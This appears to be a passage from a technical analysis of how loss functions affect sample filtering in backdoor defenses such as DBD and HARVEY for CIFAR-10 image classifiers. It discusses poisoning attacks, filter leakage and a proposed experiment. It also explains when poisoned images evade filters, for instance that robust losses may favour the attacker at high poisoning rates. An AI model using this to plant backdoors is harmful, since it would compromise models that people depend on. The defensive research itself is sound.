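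The largest gap in ASR is 1.12 points, for WaNet. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so the gap is about 100 images. Changes unrelated to the loss move the ASR by as much. When Huang and colleagues kept SCE but replaced SimCLR with MoCo-V2 or BYOL, the ASR for Blended fell from 1.73% to 0.24% and 0.51%, while the ASR for WaNet rose from 0.39% to 1.30% and 1.28%. The original version has the highest Blended figure and the lowest WaNet figure of all five versions, which looks more like chance variation in the original runs than an effect of the loss.

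### Why most losses select the same samples

The ranking part of this result follows from the formulas. CE, RCE and SCE gave the same order in the earlier ranking of eight images because all three fall strictly as p_y rises. GCE also falls strictly, since its slope, −p_y^(q−1), is always negative. For a given network, a filter that keeps the half of the samples with the lowest loss therefore keeps the half with the highest p_y under all four losses.

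This weakens a common reason for using SCE. Gao and colleagues chose it for their adaptive splitting defense because it can "amplify the difference" between clean and poisoned samples. For a given network, the amplification does not affect the first two steps of that defense, because they keep a fixed number or share of samples.

The choice of loss can affect the third step, which ranks samples by how much their loss falls during one extra epoch. Suppose the label probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 for one image and from 0.35 to 0.45 for a blurry image of a dog. Under cross entropy, the loss falls by 2.30 for the first image and 0.25 for the dog. Under SCE with the CIFAR-10 weights, it falls by 0.27 for the first and 0.43 for the dog. The order reverses because two losses can rank samples identically by loss value and still fall by different amounts for the same change in probability.

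NCE is an exception even when the filter ranks by the loss itself, because NCE's value also depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. The table shows three predictions over three classes, with the labeled class first. GCE uses q = 0.7, and RCE uses A = −4.

| Prediction | CE | GCE | RCE | NCE | NCE+RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 1.20 | 0.084 | 1.284 |
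| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 1.20 | 0.058 | 1.258 |
| 0.65, 0.34, 0.01 | 0.431 | 0.372 | 1.40 | 0.070 | 1.470 |

The first two predictions have the same loss under CE, GCE and RCE, but the second has a lower loss under NCE. The third prediction also has a lower NCE loss than the first, although it gives the label a lower probability.

Adding RCE mostly removes this effect. With ten classes and a label probability of 0.7, NCE is at most 0.012, when the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally. RCE changes by that much when the label probability changes by 0.003. NCE+RCE can therefore rank two such images differently from the other losses only if their label probabilities are within about 0.003 of each other. The losses can disagree more about images with very implausible labels, but the filter rejects those images whatever their order. So the three losses in the DBD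 test would have selected almost the same half of the images, given the same network.

### What the loss can still change

The networks differed because their last layers were trained with different losses. The choice between SCE and GCE can affect DBD only through this training. Once those layers are trained, the filter's loss is used only to rank samples, and stage 3 trains with MixMatch whichever loss the filter uses.

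Several features of DBD limit this effect. The losses for noisy labels were designed to slow memorization, but a layer on top of frozen features has little capacity to memorize. In a standard ResNet-18 with ten classes, the last layer has 5,130 weights, and DBD trains it on 50,000 images. DBD also selects a new half of the data after every epoch of fine-tuning, so it uses the half from stage 2 for only one of the 190 epochs. A difference in that first half lasts only if the network learns enough of the trigger from the poisoned samples in it that they pass the filter again.

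The label noise is also mild. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, 10% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 changed labels in only five of the ten classes. About 5% of all labels were therefore wrong, as in a poison-label attack at a 5% rate. Even with the whole network training on those labels, accuracy was 88.13% for SCE, 88.42% for GCE and 89.95% for NCE+RCE, compared with 87.38% for cross entropy. At 60% symmetric noise, the gap between SCE and NCE+RCE was almost 14 points. The two kinds of noise are not equivalent, because an attacker gives all the mislabeled examples the same label, but the comparison shows that these losses differ little when few labels are wrong.

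The three losses are also similar as training signals. For the cat photograph from the earlier examples, NCE+RCE with both weights at 1 gives the right label 8.6 times the effect of the wrong one, compared with 3.7 times for GCE and 4.6 times for SCE. Cross entropy gives the wrong label more effect than the right one, but the test leaves it out. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that these three robust losses work about equally well in this setting, not that the choice of loss doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues compared cross entropy with SCE on frozen features, where SCE halved the ASR for Blended, but they stopped the comparison before fine-tuning.

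Research on ordinary label noise gives some reason to expect that cross entropy would do well too. In *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) started networks from features learned by contrastive learning, the family of label-free methods that includes SimCLR. Under heavy noise, even plain cross entropy then beat the best semi-supervised method of the time by more than 50%. Robust losses also improved a great deal with this start. However, the experiments contained no triggers, and the danger in DBD is that the label-free features encode a trigger.

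### When the filter uses a threshold

The scale of a loss matters when a filter compares each sample's loss with a fixed threshold instead of keeping a fixed share of the samples. HARVEY uses such a threshold, marking a sample as suspect if its RCE under a deliberately backdoored network is below half the maximum. Zhao and Wressnegger also tried SCE and cross entropy in place of RCE, each with a threshold of 5.0, and tested the final network on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. The table gives the results, in percent, for each filtering loss.

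| Attack | BA, RCE | BA, SCE | BA, CE | ASR, RCE | ASR, SCE | ASR, CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.34 | 90.90 | 89.85 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Blended | 93.37 | 93.01 | 87.82 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.01 |
| Input-aware | 93.11 | 92.76 | 88.44 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| WaNet | 93.56 | 89.82 | 84.07 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

All twelve ASRs are low, so the choice of loss mainly affects accuracy. Under WaNet, switching from RCE to cross entropy lowers accuracy by 9.5 points. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this drop to a lack of clean samples in the final training set.

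This happens because the two thresholds correspond to very different label probabilities. Cross entropy is below 5.0 whenever p_y is above e^(−5), or about 0.007, while RCE is below half its maximum only when p_y is above 0.5. With cross entropy, HARVEY therefore flags every sample whose label has a probability of even 1%, which includes many clean ones. This also affects later rounds, because HARVEY trains its backdoored network on the half of the flagged samples with the lowest loss. If too many samples are flagged, that half contains more clean images and the network specializes less in the trigger. This may be why Blended has a higher ASR with cross entropy even though the filter discards more data.

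The comparison is therefore between thresholds more than between losses. Zhao and Wressnegger write that a better threshold for SCE would require knowing which samples are poisoned, and they count the fixed range of RCE as a practical advantage. But a defender can convert the RCE threshold to one for cross entropy without knowing this. A label probability of 0.5 corresponds to a cross entropy of log 2, or 0.69, so cross entropy with that threshold would split the samples of any given network exactly as RCE does. HARVEY uses RCE only to split the data, not to train, so the procedure would give the same result apart from random variation.

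The same conversion for SCE requires the maximum of RCE, but the published settings conflict. Zhao and Wressnegger report replacing the zeros in the label with 10⁻⁵, which makes the maximum −log 10⁻⁵ = 11.51 and half of it 5.76. But they give the threshold as 4.6052, which is half of −log 10⁻⁴. Their plots of RCE end at 10, so they probably used 10⁻⁴. Someone who used 10⁻⁵ with the threshold of 4.6052 would mark a sample as suspect only when p_y is above 0.6 instead of 0.5.

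If the floor was 10⁻⁴, SCE is below 5.0 when p_y is above about 0.47. This is close to the RCE cutoff, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points for BadNets and 3.7 for WaNet. Few samples should have a label probability between 0.47 and 0.50, so the difference in cutoffs alone seems too small to explain the drop in accuracy. HARVEY repeats the split 20 times, which could magnify a small difference, but the results could also vary that much from run to run. The ablation has no repeated runs to help distinguish these explanations.

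### RCE in DBD at a higher poisoning rate

The extended version of the HARVEY paper, from July 2026, includes a test that appears to contradict the ranking argument. Zhao and Wressnegger replaced SCE with RCE in DBD at a 10% poisoning rate, again on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

| Attack | Loss | BA (%) | ASR (%) | Poisoned share of the kept half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | SCE | 90.27 | 99.91 | 11.61 |
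| Blended | RCE | 90.52 | 96.83 | 6.64 |
| Input-aware | SCE | 87.91 | 83.23 | 11.58 |
| Input-aware | RCE | 86.43 | 53.25 | 4.17 |

With RCE instead of SCE, the number of poisoned images in the kept half falls from about 2,900 to 1,660 for Blended and from about 2,900 to 1,040 for the input-aware attack. The two losses rank the samples of any one network identically, so the networks must have differed. If RCE only ranked the samples, the improvement must have come from variation between runs. If RCE also trained the last layers, they could have learned less of the attacker's label. In the running example, removing the cross-entropy term reduces the gradient from the implausible "ship" label from 0.155 to 0.056, while the gradient from "cat" hardly changes.

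Zhao and Wressnegger also compare histograms of the three losses for the Blended attack, and report that clean and poisoned samples in DBD overlap strongly under cross entropy and separate much better under RCE. For a single network, changing the loss can widen the gap in such a plot but can't remove any overlap in the ranking, so the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one is the same under CE, SCE, GCE and RCE. The histograms are therefore evidence for RCE only if the last layers were trained separately with each loss.

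RCE let through more poisoned images than the roughly 500 with correct labels that Zhao and Wressnegger blame for the backdoor's return. For Blended, at least 1,100 of the poisoned images in the kept half must have come from other classes, so the filter was still accepting many false labels.

These results also show that the ASR can be a poor measure of how well a filter works. For Blended, RCE removed more than two fifths of the poisoned images that SCE let through, but the ASR fell by only three points because the remaining 1,660 were enough to create the backdoor. At low poisoning rates, fine-tuning may bring the ASR close to zero for two losses even if one lets 8 poisoned images through and the other lets 40 through.

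### What the sensitivity test leaves open

Huang and colleagues report only BA and ASR for their test, so it can't show whether the three losses filtered equally well. They counted the poisoned samples in the kept half only for SCE. They also report no spread over repeated runs, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the gaps between the losses are real.

The setting was favorable to all three losses. With SCE, the filter let through at most 38 poisoned images, so another loss could not have done much better. The target class was "cat", whose images tend to rank low whether or not they are poisoned. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, and GCE and SCE differ much more when there are many. With a hundred classes, GCE at q = 0.7 starts with about 4% of the cross-entropy gradient, compared with about 14% for SCE with the CIFAR-10 weights. Ten epochs might then be too few for GCE to train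 the last layers well.

The most important gap is at high poisoning rates, where a robust loss could even make the filter worse. Suppose the label-free features partly encode the trigger, so that the last layers receive similar inputs for a group of triggered images, and each image in the group carries either its true class, cat, or the attacker's label. The table gives the predicted probability of the attacker's label that minimizes the expected loss for the group, assuming the last layers can fit the group separately.

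| Attacker's share of the labels in the group | CE | GCE, q = 0.7 | SCE, CIFAR-10 weights | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 21% | 5% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 79% | 95% | 100% |

The robust losses lower the probability of the attacker's label when the true label is more common, which makes the poisoned images easier to reject, but raise it when the attacker's label is more common. If half of the samples in the dataset have a label probability above 0.9, the filter would reject the poisoned images in the second row after training with cross entropy but keep them after training with SCE.

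No published test of DBD shows whether this happens, because none runs the full defense with cross entropy in the filter. In the Blended re-test, RCE did better than SCE. Unless this was chance, it suggests that the attacker's label had not become the more common one for most of the poisoned images. On Tiny-ImageNet, where DBD kept more than 95% of the poisoned images in all five poison-label attacks, the robust loss may well have helped the attacker.

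### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would compare the losses on the same features and measure the filter before fine-tuning can hide the differences:

1. Poison CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with BadNets, Blended and WaNet at rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, using one easy and one hard target class on each dataset.
2. For each poisoned dataset, train SimCLR with several random seeds, and save the features from each run.
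3. On each set of features, train separate last layers with CE, GCE, SCE, RCE and NCE+RCE, choosing the learning rate and number of epochs for each loss by its accuracy on held-out training labels.
4. Score every resulting network with all five losses, and count the poisoned images in the kept half. Also record how often a poisoned image has a higher loss than a clean one, which measures the ranking at every filtering rate.
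5. Run stage 3 from the networks trained with CE and with SCE. Do this once with the usual selection after every epoch and once with the kept half fixed, swapping the two kept halves between the two networks.

Sharing the features across losses prevents differences between SimCLR runs from being mistaken for differences between losses. It also reduces the compute needed for the comparison, because each additional loss requires retraining only the last layers for about ten epochs.

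Scoring each network with every loss separates SCE's two uses in DBD, training the last layers and selecting samples. If the ranking argument is right, CE, GCE, SCE and RCE will select the same samples when they score the same network, apart from ties, and NCE+RCE will select nearly the same ones. Any larger difference between the losses would then have to come from training the last layers. The swapped runs in step 5 would show whether that difference affects the final network through the choice of samples, through the starting weights or not at all.

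The number of seeds should depend on the poisoning rate. At 5%, a count of eight poisoned images can easily vary by three from chance alone, so a few runs could not distinguish between two good filters. At 10% with the Blended trigger, the counts are in the thousands, and an effect as large as the one Zhao and Wressnegger observed should be visible in a handful of runs unless the features vary widely.
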